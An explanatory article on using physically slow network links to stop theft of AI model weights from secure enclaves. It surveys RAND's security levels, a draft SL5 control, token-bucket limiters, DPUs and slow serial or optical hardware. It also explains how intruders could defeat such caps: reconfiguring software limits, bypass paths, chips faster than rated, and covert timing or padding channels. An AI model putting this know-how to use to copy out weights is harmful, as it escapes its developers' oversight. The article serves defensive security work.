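# Physically slow network links as a limit on the theft of AI model weights

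## Weight enclaves and the case for limiting what leaves them

A physically slow network link is a proposed safeguard against the theft of large AI models. The computers that run a model would connect to the outside through hardware that cannot transmit quickly, so an intruder who controlled all of them would still need months or years to copy the model out. Researchers have discussed the idea publicly since at least 2024, and a draft security standard from March 2026 requires it. No AI developer has publicly reported operating such a link.

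### What a thief would take

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. To answer a question, a language model turns the text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they have suitable computers and know its architecture (how the weights fit together).

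*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they embody the data, computing power and improvements in training methods that make up nearly all of a model's cost. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and, on the estimate RAND used, could run the stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief might also work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

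Nobody can reverse the theft of model weights. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice, and each copy can be copied again. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can suspend a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the company's reason for guarding the weights, because thieves could run the model on outside infrastructure without Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

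Frontier weights are also very large files. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentioned "multi-terabyte model weights" but did not give the size of any particular model. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights would take up 2 TB.

### The weight enclave

Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024, is security that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design for that level, and the weight enclave is its innermost part.

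The outer part, called the SL5 Network, holds everything a developer uses to build, train and internally run its most sensitive models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. A weight enclave is an isolated network within it, located in one facility, that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. These include systems for training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Enclave machines run only code that the developer has tested, signed and expressly allowed. Offices, less capable models and the experiments that AI systems run stay in the wider SL5 Network.

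A developer may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too big for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these rules may prevent developers from training one model across several sites, or force them to do it quite differently. As a speculative example, they describe sites that train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

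Requests and new code still enter an enclave, and answers still leave it, though they go to people and programs in the surrounding network rather than to the public. The design is mainly meant for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, according to the standard, more of a model's value comes from internal research than from serving customers. Earlier proposals for output limits mostly dealt with public chatbots and programming interfaces, so their estimates of how much data must get out do not apply directly to enclaves.

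### The argument from size

Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, while file sizes are usually in bytes. One byte is eight bits, so a link of 8 megabits per second moves one megabyte per second.

Suppose that at most 100 GB can leave an enclave per day. A 1 TB file then needs ten days, whatever the intruder controls. Stolen passwords do not shorten the wait, and neither does a flaw in the operating system that nobody else knows about, because the delay comes from the link and not from any decision that a computer makes. The daily 100 GB corresponds to a steady 9.3 megabits per second. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the same file would be gone in 80 seconds. (A full estimate of the theft time, the time an intruder needs to send a usable copy, also has to allow for shrinking the weights before sending them.)

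A limit like this is tolerable only if the enclave's useful output is small, and for text it can be. An answer of 750 words takes up about 4.5 kilobytes, so a terabyte would hold more than 200 million such answers. Few other secrets are so much bulkier than the traffic around them. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt contrasts weights with the emails of dissidents and with source code, which are small enough to slip out through almost any connection. (Exfiltration is the copying of data out of a protected system without permission.)

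The argument does not extend to a model's architecture, which contains far less information than its weights. RAND pointed out that the architecture could leave over a network or in an engineer's head, and a separate RAND report (2026) covers how to protect such algorithmic knowledge. A slow link also does not prevent an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt thought that hackers who ran the model there unmonitored would probably do considerably less harm than hackers who took the weights, though still a great deal.

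Traffic into the enclave needs no comparable limit. Prompts, training data and new code could arrive at full speed through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Answers would leave through a separate slow link.

The outbound cap (the most data that can leave in a given time) must be set according to the purpose of the delay. If the defenders expect to notice the theft while it is under way, a cap that makes it take ten days may give them enough time to cut the connection. An undetected intruder can wait ten days, so the cap must instead make the theft take so long that the model has lost most of its value by the end. It must also stay in force throughout, even if the intruder has taken over the machines on both sides of it.

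### From RAND's benchmarks to a developer's controls

RAND includes output limits in two of its five security levels. Security Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and capable criminal groups, and an output limit is one of several ways it lets researchers work with the weights safely. Researchers could run any code on a server holding the weights, as long as the server's total output stayed below, for instance, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes per hour. That is about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. RAND gives the rate as "about 100 bits per second", apparently confusing bits with bytes.

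RAND also suggested that each approved researcher might receive a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who compromised all 50 could take 600 GB per year, or 60 percent of a 1 TB model. Individual quotas therefore need to be combined with a limit on the total across all accounts.

At Security Level 4, which concerns the routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups, RAND moved the limit into hardware and applied it to every continuous outbound connection. For example, "cables with limited bandwidth" could hold outbound data to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though RAND said the threshold needed more research. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB per year, so a complete copy would take twenty years. The average speed would be roughly 13 kilobits per second, slower than a telephone modem of the mid-1990s.

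The real margin is smaller than that. RAND warned that a thief could keep only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs well, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advised planners to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. If the 5 percent was calculated from the full file size, the twenty years shrink to two.

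RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and could not be introduced without severely harming legitimate use.

In a post also from 2024, Greenblatt estimates that a developer's most powerful model will probably generate, over its whole working life, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain, and perhaps about the same amount. A developer that expected to generate vastly more text than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training a better model. This reasoning is weaker for cheaper models, which developers design for heavy use. Greenblatt also proposes ways to reduce the output further, chiefly by compressing it with the help of a weaker model.

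By this argument, even a limit on outbound data somewhat larger than the weights would hinder a thief, because answers to real users would use up most of it. The thief would have to generate large amounts of fake traffic for a long time, or hide stolen data inside real answers without making them noticeably worse.

The post lists the physical cap alongside other precautions for the data centre: a single entrance, thick concrete walls, a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and several independent meters reading the same optical fibre. Greenblatt wanted the outbound cables to be "only physically capable of a limited upload rate", so that copying out all the weights would take a long time even if the monitoring and other restrictions failed.

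Greenblatt, whose proposal Redwood Research published, gave it about a 25 percent chance of ensuring, relatively cheaply, that nobody could extract the weights without defeating the building's physical security, for example by carrying them out on a thumb drive. Greenblatt saw about a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are one person's guesses about upload limits in general, with no separate estimate for slow cables. Greenblatt claimed no expertise in security and had not had specialists review the post. Greenblatt named the ratio of generated text to model size as the main unknown, and said developers could estimate it much better than outsiders.

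In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic from the computing environments that hold its weights. It described them as more experimental than the other measures announced that day. Their immediate benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It added that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, and that the controls were a step in that direction.

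Little is public about how Anthropic enforces its limits on outbound data. In February 2026 the company described them as "network-level restrictions" that make the theft of weights slower and easier to detect. They were still among its ten listed protections in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. Its public descriptions don't give the permitted rate, identify the equipment that imposes it, or specify whether an administrator could raise the limit through software, so they aren't evidence that a physical cap exists. The company designed this set of protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and places sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques outside its scope.

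### Control SC-7(10)

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, turned the physical cap into a draft requirement. Security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and former government officials took part. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The project aims to enable developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose.

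Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They keep the wording of each control and add guidance for AI developers. NIST's wording of SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control on network boundaries, requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test whether they do so, at intervals they choose. The techniques NIST lists are mostly forms of inspection, such as comparing traffic with its expected pattern or searching for messages hidden in other data. An intruder who can make stolen data look normal may get past them.

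The SL5 guidance adds a "physical bandwidth limitation on outbound flows from Weight Enclaves" to provide "deterministic throughput caps that prevent weight exfiltration, even if attempts go undetected". Developers are still supposed to meter and monitor the traffic and search it for hidden data, but the cap must limit the loss even if all those measures fail. This aim is stricter than the one Anthropic described in 2025, where the delay was meant to give detection more time.

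The control depends on the protected models being substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. The paper states that "if this assumption does not hold, alternative controls are required", but does not name the alternatives. It suggests ways to keep the assumption true, such as moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before they leave, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model could also send out only the high-level plan of an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out.

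Under the control, developers must set the limit based on the model's size and the adversary they are worried about, so that theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The control gives no number, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds among the open questions. RAND's tentative suggestion of 5 percent per year remains more concrete.

SC-7(10) is a draft control that developers are free to ignore. The document is version 0.1, with substantial revisions expected. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June 2026 and has 43 controls. Its entry for SC-7(10), the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, has the same guidance as in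 March.

That guidance uses "physical bandwidth limitation" and "hardware-enforced rate limiting" interchangeably and names no component that would impose such a limit. The two can differ, because many network switches enforce a speed limit in hardware but let an administrator change it with one command.

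## Software rate limits and what an intruder can change

If an administrator can raise a switch's speed limit with one command, so can an intruder using the administrator's account.

A software rate limit is a cap on outbound traffic set by configuration, firmware (the software built into a device) or a program. Anyone who controls the device can change it. A physical cap can be raised only by changing the hardware, because the installed components cannot transmit any faster.

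### The token bucket

Most rate limiters use a method called the token bucket. Intel, describing its work with the cloud provider Tencent Cloud, calls it a common mechanism and places it at the gateway between users and the provider's network.

The limiter keeps a count of tokens, each of which lets it send one byte. It adds tokens at a fixed rate until the count reaches a maximum, called the burst size. When a packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) arrives, the limiter compares the packet's length with the count. If there are enough tokens, it sends the packet and subtracts one token per byte. If there are too few, a limiter called a shaper holds the packet in a queue until enough tokens have built up, while one called a policer discards it.

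Suppose the limiter adds a million tokens per second, the burst size is 10 million, and the link can carry 10 gigabits per second. The bucket is full when a program starts to send a 15 MB file. The first 10 MB leave at the link's full speed, in about 8 milliseconds, and use up the tokens. The other 5 MB leave at 1 MB per second, which takes five seconds. If nothing is sent for the next ten seconds, the bucket fills again. The limiter then stops adding tokens, so a longer idle period does not allow a larger burst.

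Engineers allow bursts because ordinary traffic is uneven. A short answer that is ready all at once can leave immediately, although the long-term average stays low. The most that can leave in *t* seconds is

*b* + *r* × *t*

where *b* is the burst size and *r* is the rate at which the limiter adds tokens. In the example, that comes to 10 MB plus 86.4 GB over a day. The burst makes almost no difference to someone stealing a very large file, who would need about 11.6 days for 1 TB.

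The rate *r* is a number in the limiter's memory. If an intruder raises it to the link's capacity of 1.25 GB per second, the transfer takes a little over 13 minutes instead of 11.6 days.

### Where the limit runs

The same method works at several points between a program and the outside world.

| Where the limit runs | Who can change it | What an intruder must control |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system of the sending machine (the host) | The machine's administrator | That machine, with administrator rights |
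| Virtual switch, a program that connects the virtual machines on one computer | Whoever administers the underlying computer | The underlying computer or the system that manages it; one virtual machine is not enough |
| Network card | Usually the host's administrator, through the card's driver | The host, or the card's firmware if the host has no authority over the card |
| Router or switch | Network administrators, often from a central system | An administrator's account, the central system or the device itself |
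| Firewall | Security administrators, often from a central system | An administrator's account, the central system or the firewall itself |

Cloud Hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines, has a limit of the second kind. According to Cloud Hypervisor's *I/O Throttling*, the user who sets up a virtual machine can limit how many bytes per second pass through its network device. Software inside the virtual machine cannot change this limit. The program counts incoming and outgoing traffic separately but applies the same limit to both. This would suit an enclave badly, because prompts and new code should arrive at full speed.

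Moving the limit away from the machines that hold the weights forces an intruder to take over a second system. How much harder that is depends on how separate the two systems are. If the same staff manage the servers, switches and firewall from one console with one set of accounts, an intruder who gets into the console can change all the limits at once. The draft SL5 standard assumes an adversary capable of this.

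A limiter also has to be on every path out. A second network card, or the separate network that administrators use to manage servers, may bypass it.

Research on verifying AI agreements includes a worked example of a rate limit set in software on the host. The limit is meant to help an outside inspector confirm that a data centre is running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires the machines to exchange far more data than running a model does, so a cap on the traffic between them would obstruct it. The operator controls the machines and may want to break the agreement, so it is much like an intruder with full control.

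In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two machines with two AI chips each. A small program on each machine recorded how much traffic passed between them. Ordinary training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while a model answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A threshold of one megabyte per second clearly separated the two. A training method designed to communicate rarely also exceeded the threshold, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

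Sarbakysh and Moskvin nevertheless call this implementation "trivially spoofable", because the operator runs the software on its own machines and controls everything the inspector sees. The program also took readings only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time transfers to fall between them. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would limit such transfers. A thief who stayed just under that threshold could still take 1 TB in three weeks, though the threshold was not meant for theft. A hard limit would not depend on when readings are taken, but the operator could still switch it off.

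### A limit on a separate processor

A rate limiter can run on a data processing unit (DPU), which is a separate computer from the one being limited. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes DPUs as programmable network processors that sit between the network card and the host's main processor. Amodo, an engineering firm, tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which has 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory and runs Linux. Cloud providers use DPUs to offload work such as encrypting traffic from their main processors.

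IOValve is the most fully described system of this type. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) designed it for customers who process confidential data on rented cloud machines and trust neither the provider's software nor the software that handles their data. The paper assumes that an attacker may control everything on the host, but that the hardware, the building's physical security and IOValve itself can be trusted.

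The DPU is the host's only network device, and it ignores all administrative commands from the host. It can restart the host and reinstall its operating system. The customer loads a control program onto the DPU at the start. The DPU then accepts no outside code or commands until someone resets it. The customer can check remotely that the DPU is running the intended software.

Data then leaves as follows:

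1. Software on the host places outgoing data in a buffer in the host's memory.
2. The DPU checks that buffer at regular intervals and copies the data into its own memory, which the host cannot reach.
3. The DPU cuts or pads the data to a fixed size, encrypts it, and sends it at a fixed interval to a recipient on the customer's list.
4. If there is nothing to send, the DPU sends dummy data of the same size.

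An observer on the network therefore sees an unvarying stream of apparently random bits. This regularity closes off a covert channel, a path that carries information though nobody designed it to. Malicious software could otherwise signal to an accomplice outside by sending packets slightly earlier or later.

Separation from the host measurably weakened that kind of signalling. Lee and colleagues timed a small network operation with and without a program that fully loaded the host's memory. When the network card used the host's memory, the program raised the average delay from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an accomplice could easily detect. When the card used the DPU's memory, the delay rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

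The design reduced speed only modestly. Fine-tuning two of Meta's Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer, and the smaller model's peak rate of producing text in batches fell by 1.4 percent. Large transfers between the machines slowed by more, but the machines spent most of their time computing. Lee and colleagues consider the design less suitable for chatbots, because questions and answers vary unpredictably in length, so fixed-size messages would waste much of the network's capacity.

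IOValve controls where data goes and what an observer can learn from it, but not how much leaves. The test machines communicated over a 100-gigabit cable. However, a device that sends fixed-size messages at fixed intervals already enforces a rate, and lengthening the interval would lower it. IOValve's usual message in these tests was 256 kibibytes (262,144 bytes), so sending one per second would amount to 2.1 megabits per second, or about 23 GB per day. Lee and colleagues did not test such a setting.

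In 2026 Amodo built a prototype that uses DPUs specifically to limit bandwidth. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it works at the level of the tray, the removable unit of a server rack that holds a group of chips. They call the work a success and say it makes bandwidth limits between AI chips more credible as a verification method. They do not give the speeds it enforced or any test results, and they do not say who could change the limit.

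In separate experiments, Amodo tried to use a BlueField-3 DPU to hash all the traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which means computing a short fingerprint of each piece. The DPU's dedicated circuits levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second, and its processor cores could not reach 400 either. On a link of a few megabits per second, the same device would have ample capacity to inspect every packet as well as limit the flow.

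A DPU protects the rate limit only if the intruder controls the host but not the DPU. AMD sells a DPU that can sit in the network cable's path and take only power from the server, so the server needs no software for it. Staff manage that device over the network, so an intruder who took over the management system could presumably change its settings.

IOValve narrows this opening by rejecting commands after setup, but in an AI developer's enclave, the developer would still have to do the setup. An intruder who took over the system that sets up the DPUs could, at the next reset, install a control program with a higher limit. An intruder could also target the DPU's operating system. IOValve's own code is fewer than 3,000 lines of C, but it runs on Linux and NVIDIA's libraries, which are far larger.

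Two rate limiters from different makers, placed in series, would make a takeover harder, because traffic through both cannot exceed the lower of the two limits. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests this for rival parties to an AI agreement, each of which could install a device it made itself. A developer could adapt this by having separate teams, with separate accounts, manage the two devices.

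However, Lucid Computing's proposed cap is far too high to prevent theft. Each group of 72 AI chips could send 1 gigabit per second, averaged over a minute. That is 10.8 TB per day, enough to remove the 6 TB model in the company's example in a little over 13 hours. The cap is meant to make training uneconomic without disrupting ordinary use. When the company published the design, it had not built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

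### Chips without remote management

A rate limiter can run without an operating system, on a chip that has no network address, no user accounts and no way to receive updates remotely.

One candidate is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. *Massive QoS-aware Packet Queueing and Traffic Shaping at the Access Edge*, by Kundel, Wernet and colleagues, describes using FPGAs to queue and limit traffic in the part of a telecoms network that connects customers. For an enclave, an engineer could write the rate into the circuit as a constant rather than a setting.

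Most FPGAs load their circuit design from a memory chip whenever they start, so anyone who can write to that memory can change the constant. If no computer is connected to that memory, an intruder has to visit the device or tamper with it before delivery. Some FPGAs can be programmed only once, and a fixed-function chip has its circuits built in at the factory. Even then, designers often store the rate in a register, a small memory cell that software can write to. The limit is protected only if software has no way to change the rate, which a buyer would have to confirm for the particular device.

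These chips are still vulnerable to design mistakes. If a limiter feeds a transmitter capable of 10 gigabits per second, an error in the counting logic or a forgotten maintenance port could let data out at that full speed. If the transmitter can send only 10 megabits per second, the same error lets data out at no more than 10 megabits per second. The parts that generate the signal set this limit, so an intruder has to replace them to send data faster.

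### What "hardware-enforced" can mean

Vendors and standards use "hardware-enforced" for nearly everything described above. The term can mean that a switch's chips count the bytes, though an administrator sets the rate, or that the limiter is a program running on separate hardware such as a DPU. It can also mean that the circuit has no adjustable rate, or that the transmitter is slow. A remote intruder with enough access can defeat the limits on the switch and the DPU without physically touching either device.

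A network device's stated speed is an unreliable guide to what its hardware can do, because manufacturers often sell the same machine at several speeds and charge a fee to unlock the higher ones. Cisco, for example, sold its ISR 4331 router with a throughput of 100 megabits per second, which a performance licence raised to 300 on the same hardware. A developer choosing equipment for a slow link would need to know the fastest rate that the components can produce under any licence, firmware or configuration.

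NIST's catalogue of security controls describes hardware-enforced separation between parts of a system (control SC-49) as a stronger mechanism than the software equivalent. The SL5 standard applies SC-49 to AI accelerators and their host computers, but not to the enclave's outbound link. It covers the link under SC-7(10), where a switch with a configurable limit would arguably satisfy the words "hardware-enforced rate limiting" but not the requirement for a deterministic cap.

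### The case for software limits

Most intruders do not control the network's management systems. A thief with a researcher's stolen password, or malicious code hidden in a software library, may be able to read the weights but not reconfigure the firewall. A well-placed software limit slows these intruders as much as a physical one. RAND's security levels reflect this by moving the output limit into hardware only at Security Level 4, where the adversaries are state-sponsored groups.

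Software limits are also quick to introduce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple monitors and limiters take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks and require no new equipment. A developer that does not yet know how much data its systems send can start with a generous limit, see what breaks, and tighten it. Correcting a wrong guess about a physical cap requires buying and installing new equipment.

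Being able to change a software limit remains useful once the right rate is known. If engineers need to move a large set of records out of the enclave during an emergency, they can raise the limit for an hour and then lower it. With a physical cap, they have to wait or carry the records out on drives. Software can also put urgent traffic first and, unlike a slow transmitter, can distinguish between users, so it can give each researcher a separate quota and log who sent what.

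The ability to raise the limit is also a weakness, even without an attack. Staff may forget to restore the limit after an emergency, or a faulty update may remove it. Logs help catch such lapses if they are stored where an intruder cannot alter them.

A developer can put both a software limit and a physical limit on the same link. Suppose the software normally allows 50 GB per day and the transmitter cannot send more than 100 GB per day. An intruder who takes over the software limiter can then at most double the flow, so that stealing 1 TB takes ten days instead of twenty. If the transmitter could send 100 gigabits per second, the same takeover would make the theft more than 20,000 times faster.

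## How a link is made physically slow

A physical cap needs at least one part between the two computers that limits the data rate and that no software can adjust. Published proposals largely leave open which part to use, so choosing one requires engineering inference from industry standards, manufacturers' datasheets and a few related designs.

### From the last computer inside to the first one outside

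Suppose a short answer leaves the enclave over a serial link, which sends bits one after another along a single path. The last computer inside sends each byte to a UART (universal asynchronous receiver-transmitter), a circuit that transmits the bits at intervals set by a clock. A line driver turns the bits into voltages strong enough for a cable, or switches an LED or laser on and off for an optical fibre. At the far end, a receiver turns the voltages or light back into bits, and a second UART reassembles the bytes for the first computer outside.

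Designers can add other parts to the link. A filter smooths rapid changes in the signal. A galvanic isolator passes a signal between two circuits that have no electrical connection. An optical isolator lets light through a fibre in only one direction.

| Component | Does it limit the rate? | Can software change the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and UART | Yes, through the length of each bit | Usually, because the speed is a setting |
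| Line driver | Yes, through how fast its voltage can change | Only if the chip has a speed-selection pin and a processor controls it |
| LED or laser | Rarely; most can switch millions of times per second | No |
| Galvanic isolator | Slow types do | No |
| Optical isolator | No, it fixes only the direction | No |
| Fibre or cable | Hardly at all over a few metres | No |
| Filter | Yes | No, if its parts have fixed values |
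| Receiver | Yes, through the fastest change it can detect | Usually not |

An intruder may control the computers at both ends, so the component that limits the link's speed has to be outside both of them, and all outgoing data has to pass through it.

### Electrical serial links

RS-232, a standard from the 1960s, defines the serial port that most personal computers once had. The sending device puts a negative voltage on a wire for a one and a positive voltage for a zero. The standard covers speeds up to 20 kilobits per second, but ordinary equipment runs much faster. A common setting is 115,200 baud (symbols per second), and each symbol on this kind of link is one bit.

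Some of those bits carry no data. The UART usually adds a start bit before each byte and a stop bit after it, so eight bits of data take up ten bits on the line. At 115,200 baud, the link carries 11,520 bytes of data per second, or just under 1 GB per day. The cap should still be calculated from the line rate, which is the total number of bits per second, including start and stop bits, because an intruder who controlled both ends and found a way to drop those bits could move up to 14,400 bytes per second.

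In the classic PC design, the usual maximum of 115,200 baud comes from a crystal that ticks 1,843,200 times per second. The UART divides this rate by 16, and then by a whole number, set in software, that must be at least one. Many later ports have faster clocks. FTDI's FT232R, a common chip for connecting serial equipment to a USB port, can run at 3 million baud. A port configured for 115,200 baud may therefore be able to run 26 times as fast.

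Even with the old crystal, a program could send pulses that are not timed by the UART's clock. The classic UART has a control bit that holds the line in one state for as long as the bit is set, so that a computer can signal an interruption. A program could create the pulses by switching this bit on and off.

*Grokya*, a 2016 privacy project, had a similar problem with the direction of data flow. It connected two Raspberry Pi computers with a single wire, from the transmit pin of one to the receive pin of the other. In tests, data flowed one way, as intended. But software can reassign a Raspberry Pi's pins, so two compromised machines could have reversed the flow. The designer added a separate chip between them that physically prevented this.

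A line driver is a better place for the limit, because its speed depends on its internal circuit. Texas Instruments rates its MAX232 driver at 120 kilobits per second and its MAX3232 at 250. Some drivers, such as Maxim's MAX3237, have two rated speeds, and the voltage on one pin selects either 250 kilobits or 1 megabit per second. A designer would have to wire that pin permanently for the slower speed.

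These ratings are poor guides to a chip's maximum speed. A manufacturer guarantees that every chip will work at the rated speed in the worst permitted conditions, such as a long cable on a hot day. A typical chip on a short cable will usually run faster than its rating, and few customers need a guaranteed upper limit.

The one true upper limit in the RS-232 standard is that the driver's voltage may change by no more than 30 volts per microsecond. At that rate, a swing from minus five to plus five volts takes a third of a microsecond, which allows about 3 million bits per second. A driver could thus obey the standard while sending 150 times the nominal maximum of 20 kilobits per second.

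RS-422 and RS-485 are later standards that send each signal over a pair of wires carrying opposite voltages. Interference affects both wires about equally, so the receiver can cancel most of it by subtracting one voltage from the other. The usual guidance for RS-422 is 10 megabits per second over 12 metres, falling to 100 kilobits per second over 1,200 metres. Some current RS-485 chips are rated at 50 megabits per second.

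Manufacturers also make deliberately slow RS-485 drivers, because gradual voltage changes cause less radio interference. Maxim rates the MAX483 at 250 kilobits per second, a tenth of the rating of its otherwise similar MAX485. The MAX483's datasheet allows each voltage change to take from 250 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A chip at the fast end of that range could still transmit bits 500 nanoseconds long, which is 2 megabits per second, or eight times the rating.

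The two chips have the same pin layout, so a technician could fit the fast one by mistake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if bandwidth limits between groups of AI chips have to last for decades, they need to be more permanent than networking equipment.

### Low-rate optical links

An optocoupler is a galvanic isolator that contains an LED and a light sensor in one package. The cheapest types use a phototransistor, which is slow because electric charge builds up in it and takes time to drain away. Sharp's PC817 has a typical cut-off frequency of 80 kilohertz, above which its output weakens markedly. The 6N137, which has a faster sensor and an amplifier, is rated at 10 megabits per second. Speed also depends on the surrounding circuit, since a phototransistor responds faster with a smaller resistor at the output.

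For distances of a few metres or more, engineers can send light from an LED through plastic fibre. Broadcom's Versatile Link parts, made for factory equipment, come in versions for 40 kilobaud, 1 megabaud and 5 megabaud. Such a link suits an enclave because the fibre doesn't conduct electricity and anyone can see where it goes.

The LED seldom limits the speed of a fibre link. Broadcom sells one transmitter for glass fibre, the HFBR-1414, for links of up to 160 megabaud, and offers receivers for it that work only up to 5 megabaud. If a slow receiver is used to limit the speed, it should sit in a sealed unit on the enclave's side of the boundary. That unit would pass the signal on through a second transmitter, so that nobody outside could speed up the link by connecting a faster receiver to the fibre.

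The fastest of the old, slow options is 10BASE-FL, a 1993 standard for Ethernet over glass fibre at 10 megabits per second. It uses an LED and has no faster mode. A link of this kind would carry 108 GB per day if it ran continuously. It accepts ordinary network traffic, so a developer would not have to write special software.

Most newer Ethernet devices support several speeds. When someone connects two of them with a copper cable, each transmits a list of the speeds it supports, and they use the fastest one they share. This process is called autonegotiation. An administrator can restrict a port to 10 megabits per second, but that is a setting and can be changed. A fibre converter that supports only 10BASE-FL has no faster mode, so it limits the link to 10 megabits per second whatever speed the computers at each end are set to use. Buyers would need to check the exact model, because some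 similar-looking converters also support 100 megabits per second.

### Shannon's limit

All these figures assume that the sender uses the signals for which the parts were designed. An intruder might invent a better encoding. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon derived a limit that applies to every possible encoding:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the channel's capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which information can cross with arbitrarily few errors. *B* is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies that gets through. *S* and *N* are the signal power and noise power at the receiver, measured over that range. The base-2 logarithm converts the number of distinguishable signal levels into bits.

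*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this formula to hidden signals in data centres, using the example of a channel 10 kilohertz wide. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, the capacity is 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 66,582 bits per second. Strengthening the signal another 10,000 times raises the capacity only to about 199,000, because the signal strength is inside the logarithm. Doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity.

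Telephone modems illustrate the formula. Telephone exchanges filtered each call to a band about 3.1 kilohertz wide. With a signal about 3,000 times stronger than the noise, that gives a capacity of roughly 36,000 bits per second, and by 1996 modems had reached 33,600. Broadband equipment later sent tens of megabits per second over the same copper wires by bypassing the exchange's voice filters. The low limit had come from the filters rather than the wire, so RAND's "cables with limited bandwidth" are an unpromising way to cap a link's speed unless something else in the path restricts the signal.

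### Bits hidden in timing

Counting the bytes on a link can miss information carried by their timing. On the 115,200-baud link, each byte lasts 86.8 microseconds. Suppose a program waits between 0 and 15 microseconds before each byte, in one-microsecond steps, and an accomplice outside can measure the waits. The sixteen possible waits encode four extra bits per byte. Each byte now takes 94.3 microseconds on average but conveys 12 bits instead of 8, so the information rate rises by 38 percent while the byte rate falls slightly.

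*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists other places to hide information on a network link. A sender can put messages in the padding that fills out short packets. On a fibre designed to carry data in the brightness of the light, it can also use the light's polarisation or phase. A cap calculated from the line rate already includes padding, but timing, polarisation and phase can carry data beyond that cap.

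A filter also limits the timing channel. A filter that blocks everything above 10 kilohertz spreads each pulse over tens of microseconds, so a pulse that started one microsecond late comes out with almost the same shape as one sent on time. The accomplice can tell them apart only if the slight difference stands out from the noise. Shannon's limit includes any information carried by differences the accomplice could detect, so on a 10-kilohertz channel with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, data and hidden timing bits together cannot exceed 66,582 bits per second.

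Real filters, however, cut off gradually, which can let through more data than the cap is meant to allow. The simplest filter, a resistor and a capacitor, still passes about a tenth of the signal's voltage at ten times its cut-off frequency. If the signal is a million times more powerful than the noise, the filtered signal stays above the noise up to a thousand times the cut-off frequency.

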